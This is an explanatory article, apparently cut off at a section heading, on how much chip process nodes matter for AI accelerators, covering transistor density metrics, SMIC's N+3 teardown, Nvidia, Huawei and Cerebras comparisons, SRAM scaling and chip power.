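# Process-node advantage in AI accelerators: transistor density, performance per watt, and how much they matter beside architecture and software

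## Process nodes, AI accelerators and performance per watt: the basic terms

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a name such as N7, N5 or 3 nm. A newer node fits more transistors into each square millimetre of silicon and uses less energy each time a transistor switches. AI accelerators, the chips that train and run neural networks in data centres, can benefit from both improvements because they contain tens of billions of transistors and draw hundreds of watts each.

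A designer whose manufacturer is a node or two ahead therefore starts with an advantage. Its size is hard to establish, because accelerators also differ in the amount of silicon they use, circuit layout, arithmetic precision and software. Two comparisons illustrate this. The first is between two Nvidia accelerators, the A100 of 2020, designed for a 7 nm process, and the H100 of 2022, designed for a 4 nm one. The second is between Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei, which in 2026 builds its accelerators on a process about half as dense as the one Nvidia uses for its newest, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

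### Transistors, foundries and node names

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others, the source and the drain. Four transistors make a logic circuit called a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of NAND gates alone, including the multipliers that neural networks need. Each time a transistor switches, it moves a small electric charge, which uses energy in proportion to the square of the supply voltage. Smaller transistors move less charge and so use less energy.

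A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan; SMIC is the leading one in China. A foundry sells finished wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across that hold many copies of the customer's design. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. The foundry also supplies design rules that set how thin and how close together the lines may be, data on how the transistors behave, and a library of ready-made circuit cells. Moving a design to a process with different rules means redoing much of the work. Foundries therefore follow a new node with improved versions that keep its rules, and they go on selling older processes for years. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm processes brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5 nm 28%, 7 nm 10% and the new 2 nm process 8%, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

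According to the journalist Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, until the mid-1990s the nanometre figure in a node's name matched both the length of the gate and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank these features by about 30%, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Manufacturers then began to shrink the gate faster than everything else, and transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011 Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. The Intel veteran Paolo Gargini told Moore that by then the number had "absolutely no meaning". Most of the critical features of a 7 nm transistor are considerably larger than 7 nm.

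Names such as "7 nm" and "4 nm" label process generations, or sometimes variants within a generation. TSMC describes its N4 process as an enhanced version of N5, with compatible design rules. Nvidia's H100, usually listed as a 4 nm chip, uses 4N, a variant in the same 5 nm family that TSMC tailored for Nvidia. SMIC calls the successors of its 14 nm process N+1, N+2 and N+3, without giving a figure in nanometres.

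A single real measurement doesn't settle which of two processes is ahead either. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a minimum wire spacing of 32.5 nm for N+3, a process from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Intel's latest processors on its 18A process have a wider spacing, 36 nm. Yet N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre by SemiAnalysis's count, as Tom's Hardware reports it, just ahead of TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million and well behind 18A. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a much better yardstick than any name or single length, though engineers calculate it in more than one way.

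### How foundries shape and print transistors

In the older flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. When the channel is very short, a gate on one side can't shut it off properly, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. The FinFET reduces this leakage by shaping the channel as a thin upright fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. Intel adopted this design in 2011, and TSMC used it through its N3 generation. In a nanosheet, or gate-all-around, transistor, the channel consists of several thin stacked sheets, and the gate surrounds each one completely. TSMC's first node of this type is N2. Its successor, A16, adds power lines on the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wires on the front.

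In lithography, a machine projects light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer to print the circuit pattern. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the finest work use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines much closer than about 76 nm, centre to centre. To print finer lines, a foundry either divides the pattern among several exposures or grows a thin film on the sides of each printed line and uses the film as a pair of new lines, which halves the spacing. One halving gives 38 nm. SMIC needs a second halving for the wires in its N+3 process, which are 32.5 nm apart, and Tom's Hardware reports quadruple patterning, with its additional masking and etching. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of spoiling a die.

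TSMC made the original N7 with DUV alone and says N7+ was its first EUV process in volume production. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC makes both N+2 and N+3 with DUV.

| Node | Foundry | Volume production | Transistor; lithography | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | TSMC | 2018 | FinFET; DUV | Nvidia A100 (2020) |
| N5, N4 | TSMC | 2020, 2022 | FinFET; EUV | Nvidia H100 (2022), Blackwell B200 and B300 (2024–25) |
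| N3 | TSMC | 2022 | FinFET; EUV | Nvidia Rubin (2026), on the N3P version |
| N2 | TSMC | late 2025 | nanosheet; EUV | AMD MI450 (announced) |
| A16 | TSMC | expected around the end of 2026 | nanosheet with backside power; EUV | Nvidia Feynman (expected 2028) |
| N+2 | SMIC | in phones by 2023 | FinFET; DUV | Huawei Ascend 910C (2025), part of the output |
| N+3 | SMIC | in phones by 2025 | FinFET; DUV | Huawei Ascend 950 (2026) |

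SMIC publishes no roadmap for these processes, so the dates for N+2 and N+3 come from analysts who took phones apart. They found N+2 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S processor, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identifies N+3 in the Kirin 9030 but places the process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The Ascend 910C is a poor sample of what SMIC can do because Huawei also used TSMC dies in it. The N2 entry for AMD is based on OC3D's *TSMC starts N2 volume production, starting its 2nm era*.

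The date for TSMC's A16 process has moved. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the process would be ready in 2026 but volume production would begin in 2027, when customers wanted it, according to Tom's Hardware's April report *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). At the end of November, TSMC expected production to start around the turn of the year, with the first chips about a year later, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026).

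### The parts of an AI accelerator

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, trillions of times. The circuit that does this is called a multiply-accumulate unit. An accelerator's logic die holds many thousands of these units alongside SRAM, a fast memory that needs six transistors for each bit. The SRAM stores the numbers the units will use next, but it is far too small to hold a large model.

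The model is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies beside the logic die. DRAM stores a bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so it is much more compact than SRAM, but it is also slower. Stacking the dies and connecting them to the logic through thousands of short wires partly makes up for the lower speed. Memory bandwidth can still limit how fast a chip produces tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose a model's parameters fill 100 GB and the chip must read all of them to produce each token for a single user. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with the faster memory, moves 4 TB a second, so each token takes at least 25 milliseconds and the user gets at most 40 a second. Nvidia's B300 moves 8 TB a second, so its limit is 80 tokens a second. Adding multipliers would raise neither limit. Operators group requests together so that each read of the parameters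 serves many users.

Lithography also limits die size. A standard machine exposes a field of 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at once, so designers cannot print a larger die in one piece. This is called the reticle limit, after the reticle, or mask, that carries the pattern. To get past it, designers put several dies in one package on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with dense wiring that connects the dies to each other and to the HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two logic dies, each nearly at the reticle limit, with eight HBM stacks. Foundries now measure package size in reticles. TSMC (2026) produces 5.5-reticle packages, about 4,700 mm² in area, and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028 with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks.

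"Chip" can mean one die or the whole packaged device, which can easily make comparisons misleading. An H100 has one logic die and a B300 has two, so a "per chip" gain from the H100 to the B300 includes the effect of doubling the silicon.

Large models need many packages working together, so accelerators are linked to one another. The fastest links connect a limited group, called a scale-up system, that works almost as one machine. Epoch AI notes that each GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack can send 900 GB a second to the others, but only 100 GB a second outside the rack.

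### FLOPS, number formats and performance per watt

Manufacturers state the speed of an accelerator in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. One multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is 10¹² operations a second and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 10¹⁵. The stated figures are peaks, which assume that every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. Real programs leave many units idle while data is fetched. A workload's utilisation is the share of the peak that it achieves.

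A FLOPS figure means little without its number format. FP16 represents a number with 16 bits, using one for the sign, five for the scale and ten for the digits. FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 only 4, which allows just 16 values. Shorter formats need smaller multipliers, less memory and less data traffic, but they introduce rounding errors that some models tolerate and others do not. An accelerator's peak FLOPS often doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, about the same figure as the H100 in FP8, but in FP8 the Ascend reaches 1 PFLOPS, about half as much as the H100.

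Performance per watt is the rate of work divided by the power it takes. A watt is a joule per second, so FLOPS per watt is the same as operations per joule. For a finished service, the measure can be tokens per joule. The A100 has a peak of 312 TFLOPS in FP16 and a rated power of 400 W, which gives 0.78 TFLOPS per watt. The H100 has 989 TFLOPS at 700 W, or 1.41 TFLOPS per watt. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast because it is 1.8 times as efficient and draws 1.75 times the power.

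A performance-per-watt figure has to state which equipment's power it counts, because a server also powers processors, fans and network cards, and a data centre powers its cooling. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia advertises 5.4 times the performance per megawatt for Rubin as for Blackwell. Foundries promise much less for a full step between nodes. From N2 to A14, its successor due in 2028, TSMC offers at most 30% less power at the same speed, which is 1/0.7, or 1.43, times the performance per watt. Nvidia moved between different nodes, but no single step comes near 5.4, so most of that gain must come from something other than the process node.

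### Dividing the gap between two chips

The task is to divide the performance gap between two accelerators among its causes. Peak speed is the product of four quantities: silicon area, transistors per square millimetre, operations per transistor per clock cycle, and clock rate. The process limits transistor density and influences clock rate. Package and die size determine area, while design and number format determine operations per transistor. Software affects utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved in practice.

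Power separately limits a chip's speed, since the chip cannot do more operations per second than its rated power divided by the energy each operation uses. If a denser process did not also reduce the energy per operation, a power-limited chip would have more transistors than it had the power to switch.

Because the factors multiply, each can be divided out in turn. The A100 and H100 have dies of nearly the same size, 826 and 814 mm², and their FP16 figures use the same format, so the H100's 3.2-fold advantage has to come from density, design, clock rate and its larger power budget. In FP4, the B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS and the Ascend 950 reaches 2, a factor of 6.75. Nvidia uses two dies near the reticle limit and Huawei uses two of about 400 mm², which explains a factor of roughly two. Epoch AI attributes the remaining factor of a little over three to transistor density and other differences,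 including the design of the arithmetic cores, clock speed and the power each chip may draw.

For a buyer, the cheaper chip may be good enough. At the prices Epoch AI assumes ($40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT), Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times the FP4 arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. A planner whose data centre has a fixed grid connection cares more about operations per joule, because a chip 1.8 times as efficient does 1.8 times the work on the same supply. Export policymakers need to know which part of the gap their rules can maintain. Denying a country EUV machines preserves a lead in density and energy per switch, but a lead in design or software can shrink regardless of access to the machines. For 2026, Epoch AI finds that HBM supply is the tightest limit on Huawei's output.

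## Measuring how dense a process and a finished chip are

Transistor density is measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), both for processes and for finished chips. A process's density is how tightly it packs small standard circuits at their most compact. A finished chip's density is its transistor count divided by its area, and it is almost always lower than the density of the process used to make it. Comparing a chip's density with a process's density can therefore mislead. Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes, averages 98 MTr/mm², less than the 113 of SMIC's N+3 process, but TSMC's 5 nm process reaches 138 when measured the same way as N+3.

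### Gate pitch, cell height and the Bohr metric

Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that software places side by side in rows. All the cells in a row have the same height, and each is a whole number of gate pitches wide. A gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact in between. Each gate runs the full height of the cell and controls two transistors, one of each electrical type. A NAND cell with four transistors is therefore three pitches wide, two for its gates and one to isolate it from its neighbour.

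The usual way to turn these dimensions into a density comes from Intel. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, proposed reviving an old formula when Mark Bohr was Intel's director of process architecture:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A scan flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit between clock ticks and has extra parts for testing. It is much larger than a NAND gate, and both are very common, so the weights represent the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. In effect, the formula gives the density of an imaginary die with 60% of its area in NAND gates and 40% in flip-flops.

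Angstronomics, a site that analyses chip processes, supplies the cell widths. A NAND gate has 4 transistors in 3 gate pitches, and a flip-flop has about 32 in 19. One gate pitch times one cell height is the smallest slot in a row, so the average number of transistors per slot is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19 = 1.474. A square millimetre is 10¹² nm², which gives a rule that fits on the back of an envelope:

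density in MTr/mm² = 1,474,000 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height, both in nm)

SMIC's N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which gives a slot of 12,996 nm² and a density of 113.4 MTr/mm². TSMC's N6, at 57 by 240 nm, has a density of 107.7 MTr/mm². When two processes have similar cells, the constant cancels and density varies as 1/(gate pitch × cell height). If SMIC shrank N+3 to 54 by 198 nm, the slot would be 10,692 nm² and the density 113.4 × 12,996/10,692 = 137.8 MTr/mm², the same figure SemiAnalysis projects for a possible N+4.

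Gate pitch and cell height are enough to compare the density of two processes only if their cells are similar. TSMC's N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6, but its density is only 90.6 because it puts two dummy gates between neighbouring cells where N6 uses one. This makes every N7 cell one pitch wider, which the gate pitch doesn't show. The NAND gate then has 4 transistors in 4 pitches and the flip-flop has 32 in 20, so the average falls to 1.24 transistors per slot. SemiWiki reports that Intel gained about 20% in density by going from two dummy gates to one on its 10 nm process.

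TSMC's processes support Bohr's complaint about simpler measures. A popular shortcut multiplies the gate pitch by the tightest metal pitch, which is the spacing of the finest wires. These pitches are 57 and 40 nm for N7 and 51 and 28 nm for N5, according to Angstronomics, and 48 and 23 nm for N3E, the mainstream 3 nm version, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*. The shortcut predicts that density rises by a factor of 1.60 from N7 to N5 and 1.29 from N5 to N3E. Angstronomics puts the densities at 90.6, 137.6 and 215 million transistors per mm², which gives factors of 1.52 and 1.56. The shortcut overestimates the first gain and greatly underestimates the second because it leaves out how many wires and fins a cell contains.

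Node names are an even less reliable guide to density. On the Bohr metric, Intel's 10 nm process, at about 100 MTr/mm², is denser than TSMC's N7, and Samsung's 4LPE, a "4 nm" process, is slightly less dense than TSMC's N5. Intel has since renamed its processes to give customers a more accurate view of how the processes compare, and its 10 nm family is now called Intel 7.

The metric leaves out SRAM (which Bohr wanted foundries to report separately) and analog circuits. It also describes only one library of cells, normally the densest available. TSMC's N5 has faster cells with three fins per transistor instead of two, and these reach only 92.3 MTr/mm². Different analysts also get different densities for the same process, so a ratio is reliable only when both figures come from the same analyst. SemiAnalysis puts N+3 38% below the dense library of Intel's 18A, which makes 18A about 184. All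 About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites a TechInsights estimate of about 238 for 18A, along with 313 for TSMC's N2. Comparing that 238 with the 113.4 for N+3 would overstate 18A's density relative to N+3 by nearly a third.

### The teardown of SMIC's N+3

The N+3 dimensions above come from the June 2026 SemiAnalysis teardown. STEEL Team and colleagues cut through the logic and memory of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor and the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip made on TSMC's N6, and measured the cross-sections with an electron microscope. The comparison is useful for judging export controls because the two processes have similar density, but only TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted.

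| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Finest wires (metal 0) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Gate contact above the working transistor | yes | no |
| Bohr density | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 107.7 MTr/mm² |

SMIC's 5% advantage comes entirely from its shorter cell, which took nearly every technique available. Each transistor has two fins instead of the three or four in the first FinFET processes, which makes the cell shorter but reduces the transistor's current. The contact to the gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor, so the cell needs no extra strip at the side. Neighbouring cells have a single break between them. SMIC also halves the spacing of metal 0, the lowest layer of wires, twice. Metal 1 and metal 2, at 38 and 40 nm, need one halving. The N6 wires that the lab measured need at most one.

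The tight pitch makes the Kirin's metal 0 trenches taper visibly toward the bottom, much more than those in the layers above. SMIC seems to offer only one cell library. The lab found the same two-fin cells in all three types of processor core, whereas N6 customers can use larger, faster three-fin cells where a circuit needs them.

The 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm of Intel's latest processors, but metal 0 mostly connects transistors inside a single cell. Signals between cells travel on higher layers, which can limit the design however fine metal 0 is. Intel's 18A also has its power lines on the back of the wafer, so the wires on the front can be spaced relatively far apart. N+3's finest wires are 19% closer together than N6's, but its density is only 5% higher.

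The gain over SMIC's previous process, N+2, is larger. Gate pitch and cell height each fell by 9.5%, so the slot shrank by 18%. The Kirin's main processor cores, excluding their private cache, shrank by 21 to 22%, and a graphics unit shrank by 28% even though Huawei added ray tracing to it. Some of that reduction must come from Huawei's better layout, so the size of the cores alone would overstate how much SMIC's process improved.

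The projection for N+4 assumes that SMIC reduces the number of metal 0 tracks in each cell from five to four and brings the two types of transistor closer together. Metal 2 would then also need double halving. At 137.8 MTr/mm², this process would match TSMC's N5 of 2020, and SemiAnalysis expects the step to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3. A further step with power contacts on the back of the wafer might reach 53 by 170 nm, or 163.6 MTr/mm². Nobody has measured either process, so both densities are calculated from projected dimensions.

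### Transistors per square millimetre in Nvidia's accelerators

A finished chip's density is its transistor count divided by its die area. The transistor counts for the A100, H100 and Blackwell come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, and Nvidia gives 336 billion for Rubin across two compute dies. Nvidia has not published the die areas of Blackwell or Rubin, so the table gives a range for both. AnandTech estimated more than 800 mm² for each Blackwell die, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives around 800 mm² for each Rubin die. Neither die can exceed the reticle limit of 858 mm².

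| Chip (one die) | Process | Transistors | Area | MTr/mm² | Share of process peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 66 | 72% |
| H100 | 4N | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 | 71% |
| Blackwell | 4NP | 104 billion | 800–858 mm² | 121–130 | 88–94% |
| Rubin | N3P | 168 billion | 800–858 mm² | 196–210 | 91–98% |

The last column divides by the Bohr densities from Angstronomics, which are 90.6 for N7, 137.6 for N5 (the family that includes 4N and 4NP) and 215 for N3E, which N3P is based on.

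Transistor density rose by a factor of 1.50 from the A100 to the H100, less than the 1.8 times that TSMC had advertised for logic on N5 over N7. Most of the gap exists because TSMC's figure overstated the gain. TSMC got it by laying out one processor core, the Arm Cortex-A72, on both processes. Such a core can be small and slow or large and fast, so each process has a curve of area against speed, and the foundry can pick which points on the two curves to compare. Analysts who multiplied N7's density by TSMC's claimed gain arrived at about 171 MTr/mm² for N5, which no real chip came near. Angstronomics then measured the cells on electron microscope images of Apple's A15, found dimensions of 51 by 210 nm, and calculated a density of 137.6 MTr/mm². That is 1.52 times N7's density, close to Nvidia's 1.50.

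Accelerators still sit well below peak density. Apple's A14, on N5, averages 134 MTr/mm², close to the process's peak of 137.6, because phone chips mostly use the densest cells. A data-centre chip can draw more power and needs speed, so its designers choose larger cells that carry more current. MediaTek made a similar choice on its latest phone processor, according to *ISSCC 2026*, a report on the chip industry's main circuits conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). TSMC's 3 nm processes offer a gate pitch of 48 or 54 nm. MediaTek used 54 nm for its fastest cores, which lowered density by about 11% but raised speed by 4.6% at the same leakage.

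Blackwell's density is harder to explain. Its process belongs to the same family as the H100's and, according to a Maximum PC article on Readly (2024), would not allow substantially more transistors in a given area. But even if each die filled the whole reticle, Blackwell would be 23% denser than the H100, so most of the gain must have come from Nvidia's design. AMD has described how design can increase density, and Ahmad and colleagues give the details. From the MI300X to the MI355X accelerator, AMD doubled the matrix throughput of each compute unit without increasing the total area. The move from N5 to N3P accounted for most of the extra density. Two more layers of wiring let AMD fill the rows of standard cells more completely, and AMD also designed its own cells and had its software place them more tightly.

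Rubin's figure looks too high, because an accelerator with fast cells, memory interfaces and long wires should not exceed 90% of its process's peak density. One possible reason is that Nvidia's 336 billion includes transistors outside the two compute dies. An unconfirmed report in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* put Rubin's input and output circuits on a separate die, made on a 5 nm-class process. If so, the area in the table is too small, and 196–210 is an upper bound on Rubin's density.

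### SRAM cells from N7 to N2

The Bohr metric doesn't include SRAM, and accelerators contain a lot of it. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Its density is usually measured by the area of the smallest six-transistor cell, which was 0.027 µm² on TSMC's N7 and 0.021 µm² on N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported 0.0199 µm² for the first version of N3, which is 5% smaller than on N5. For N3E, the version most customers use, it reported 0.021 µm², the same as on N5.

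Sources disagree on whether N2's SRAM cell is smaller than N3E's. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives N2's cell as 0.0175 µm², but TSMC's research page *Memory* gives 0.021 µm², the same as N3E's. The smaller number may have come from scaling N3E's cell by the ratio of two memory densities, 31.8 for N3E and 38 for N2, which gives the same result. Those densities aren't comparable, because the first is WikiChip's estimate and the second is TSMC's result for a finished memory block. TSMC itself reports a density 1.1 times that of the previous node, which it achieved by improving the circuits around the cells.

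From N7 to N2, the densest SRAM cell became 1.29 times as dense. Logic became nearly three times as dense over the same period, based on Angstronomics' densities up to N3E and TSMC's claimed 1.2-fold gain from N3E to N2P, an improved version of N2. The densest SRAM cell did not shrink at all from N5 to N2, and faster SRAM cells shrank somewhat, but far less than logic. In MediaTek's data for that span, which Ahmad and colleagues reproduce, logic area fell by 40%, while the high-current SRAM cell with eight transistors shrank by 18% and the six-transistor version by 2%. MediaTek responded by designing a ten-transistor cell that follows ordinary logic design rules. Despite the extra transistors, it stores 22 to 63% more bits per square millimetre than the foundry's eight-transistor cell.

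SRAM can also distort a transistor count. At WikiChip's figure of 31.8 mebibits per square millimetre and six transistors per bit, a memory block holds about 200 MTr/mm². Logic on N5 holds only 138 MTr/mm², so a designer could raise a chip's average density just by adding cache. Logic on N3E is slightly denser than the memory block, at 215 MTr/mm².

SMIC trails TSMC by less in SRAM than in logic. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate N+3's smallest SRAM cell at 0.026 µm², slightly smaller than N7's. TSMC's current cell is 1.24 times as dense as N+3's, whereas its N3E logic is 1.9 times as dense. A chip that consists largely of SRAM therefore loses much less from being made on SMIC's process than the logic densities suggest. The estimate covers only the cells themselves, and in the Kirin's large cache the circuits around the cells take up about a third of the area.

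### The density of a mixed die

To find what a new process does for a whole die, divide the old die into parts. Let a part occupy a share *a* of the old area and let the new process make it *s* times as dense. The part then needs *a/s* of the old area. Adding up the parts gives the new die size, and the reciprocal is the gain in density:

gain = 1 ÷ Σ (*a* ÷ *s*)

TSMC claims that N2P has 1.2 times the logic density and 1.15 times the chip density of N3E, a good test of how logic density translates into chip density. TSMC's rough guide for an N3E chip was 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, such as the ones that send signals off the die. If only the logic in that mix shrinks, the chip takes up 0.5/1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.917 of its former area, a density gain of 1.09 times. If SRAM also becomes 1.1 times denser, as TSMC reports for its memory blocks, the gain rises to 1.12. Reaching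 1.15 also requires analog density to rise by about a tenth. TSMC may have assumed that, or it may have used a mix with more logic.

For A14, TSMC gives only a figure for logic density, which is more than 20% higher than N2's. A finished chip would probably be 1.09 to 1.15 times as dense as one on N2, and certainly not 1.2 times.

One common mistake is to average the scaling factors. If logic fills half the die and becomes three times as dense while the other half does not change, the average is 2, but the true gain is 1/(0.5/3 + 0.5) = 1.5, and it could never pass 2 however far logic shrank. Another mistake is to use shares of transistors in place of shares of area, or to carry the old shares over to the next node. WikiChip Fuse estimated the area of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's N16 the chip takes up 255 mm², of which SRAM is 17.6%. On N5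 it takes up 56 mm², of which SRAM is 22.5%. On N3 it takes up 44 mm², and SRAM, which still covers 12.58 mm², is nearly 30% of the die. As SRAM's share grows, further gains in logic density shrink the whole chip less.

The formula describes the same design on a new process, and designers seldom port a chip unchanged. Tom's Hardware lists TSMC's chip-density claims as 1.3 times for N3E over N5 and a further 1.04 times for N3P, or 1.35 times together. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors per die as Blackwell on roughly the same area. That is more than TSMC claims for the process, so the rest must come from a different mix of circuits, tighter layout or the counting problem described above.

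### Cerebras's wafers on 7 nm and 5 nm

Several things usually change at once between accelerators, which makes them harder to compare. Cerebras, an American company that makes a single processor out of almost an entire wafer, has come close to a controlled experiment. Its WSE-2 uses TSMC's 7 nm process and its WSE-3 uses 5 nm. Both are squares of 46,225 mm², and Cerebras says the two draw the same power. It then ran the WSE-3 wafer at twice the clock rate, as the WSE-3 Turbo.

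| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| Transistors | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| MTr/mm² | 56 | 87 | 87 |
| Cores | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| Peak performance | 62.5 PFLOPS | 125 PFLOPS | 250 PFLOPS |
| System power per wafer | up to 23 kW | 23 kW | about 42–45 kW |

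*Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* lists the WSE-2's area, transistor count and memory, and ZDNET's *AI startup Cerebras unveils the WSE-3* gives its peak performance. The peak figures assume data full of zeros that the cores can skip. On ordinary data, the WSE-2 reaches 7.5 PFLOPS in FP16, according to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*.

Cerebras's density rose by a factor of 1.54 from 7 nm to 5 nm, very close to the 1.52 that Angstronomics measured for the process and again far below 1.8. Cerebras reached 62% of the process peak on 7 nm and 63% on 5 nm, while Nvidia reached 72% and 71%. The two companies' designs are quite different, yet each kept about the same fraction. This is decent evidence that the Bohr ratio predicts the density gain a customer will get when its style of design doesn't change.

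The mixed-die formula is less accurate here. SemiAnalysis says that SRAM covers half of the wafer and compute cores the other half. With factors of 1.29 for SRAM and 1.52 for logic, the formula predicts a gain of 1.39. Cerebras exceeded that because it reduced SRAM's share of the wafer and used the area for arithmetic. At the old share, memory could have grown by more than a quarter, but it grew by a tenth. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributes the doubling of peak performance to 5.9% more cores, a clock perhaps 5% faster, and a new arithmetic unit that handles eight FP16 numbers at a time instead of four and does about 1.8 times the work.

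Cerebras doubled peak performance with 1.54 times the transistors. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from how it used them. But SRAM bandwidth rose by only 5%, so a program limited by memory bandwidth would have gained about that much from the move to 5 nm.

The previous step, from 16 nm to 7 nm, was larger. The WSE-2 had 2.125 times as many cores as the first WSE on the same area. Cerebras used most of that shrink to add cores, so the core count is a fair stand-in for density. TSMC claims that N7 has 3 times the logic density of N16.

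The Turbo is the opposite case, in which the clock doubles and the process stays the same. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) explain in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that better power delivery and cooling allow the faster clock. Peak performance and memory bandwidth double on the same silicon, but power nearly doubles too, so performance per watt improves slightly at best. If Cerebras had announced the Turbo under a new node name, anyone comparing peak figures would have wrongly credited the process with the doubling.

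Among finished chips made on the 5 nm family of processes, transistor density is 87 MTr/mm² for the WSE-3, 98 for the H100, 121 to 130 for Blackwell and 134 for Apple's A14. The highest figure is 1.54 times the lowest, a difference as large as the whole step from 7 nm to 5 nm. Inferring the node from a single product's density, without the process dimensions, can therefore easily be wrong by a full node.

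### Counting stacked layers

Dividing transistors by area assumes one layer of transistors, but some chips now have two. Huawei's LogicFolding bonds layers of logic on top of one another. Its density roadmap reaches 215 MTr/mm² in 2030 and 295 in 2031, and Huawei compares the 2031 figure with a foundry's 14A process. Huawei calculates these densities by adding up the transistors in all the layers and dividing by the footprint, the area that the stack covers.

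STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, which stacks an N2 die on an N3P die, and got 460 MTr/mm² for 2026. That is denser than any TSMC process because it counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. A foundry has to pattern and pay for both dies, so the count should be divided by their combined area, which gives an average of 230 MTr/mm².

Footprint density matters to someone fitting a chip into a phone, but it can rise without any improvement in the process. Stacking two full layers of the existing N+3 would give 227 MTr/mm², already more than Huawei plans for 2030.

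## Turning a foundry's figures into power and speed

Density determines how many transistors fit on a die, but the power supply and cooling limit how many can switch at once. Foundries therefore also make claims about each new node's power and speed. TSMC claims that N2P is 18% faster than N3E at the same power, or uses 36% less power at the same speed. Converting those figures into a gain for an accelerator requires knowing the equation for a chip's power and which process the foundry used as its baseline.

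### The power equation

A digital chip spends most of its power charging and discharging its wires and transistor gates. The rest leaks through transistors that should be off:

P = αCV²f + VI

C is the capacitance of the circuits (the charge they take per volt), V the supply voltage, f the clock rate and I the leakage current. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average clock cycle. In the talk *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) gives the energy of one switching event as ½CV². Charging and then discharging a circuit takes two such events, so the equation uses CV².

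Leakage aside, power and operations per second are both proportional to the clock rate, so the energy per operation is proportional to CV², where C is the switched capacitance and V the supply voltage. Slowing the clock without lowering the voltage saves power but slightly raises the energy per operation, because the transistors leak for longer during each one. Lowering the voltage does reduce the energy per operation. A cut from 0.75 to 0.70 V, about 7%, saves 13% of the switching energy.

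### Dennard scaling and the end of falling voltages

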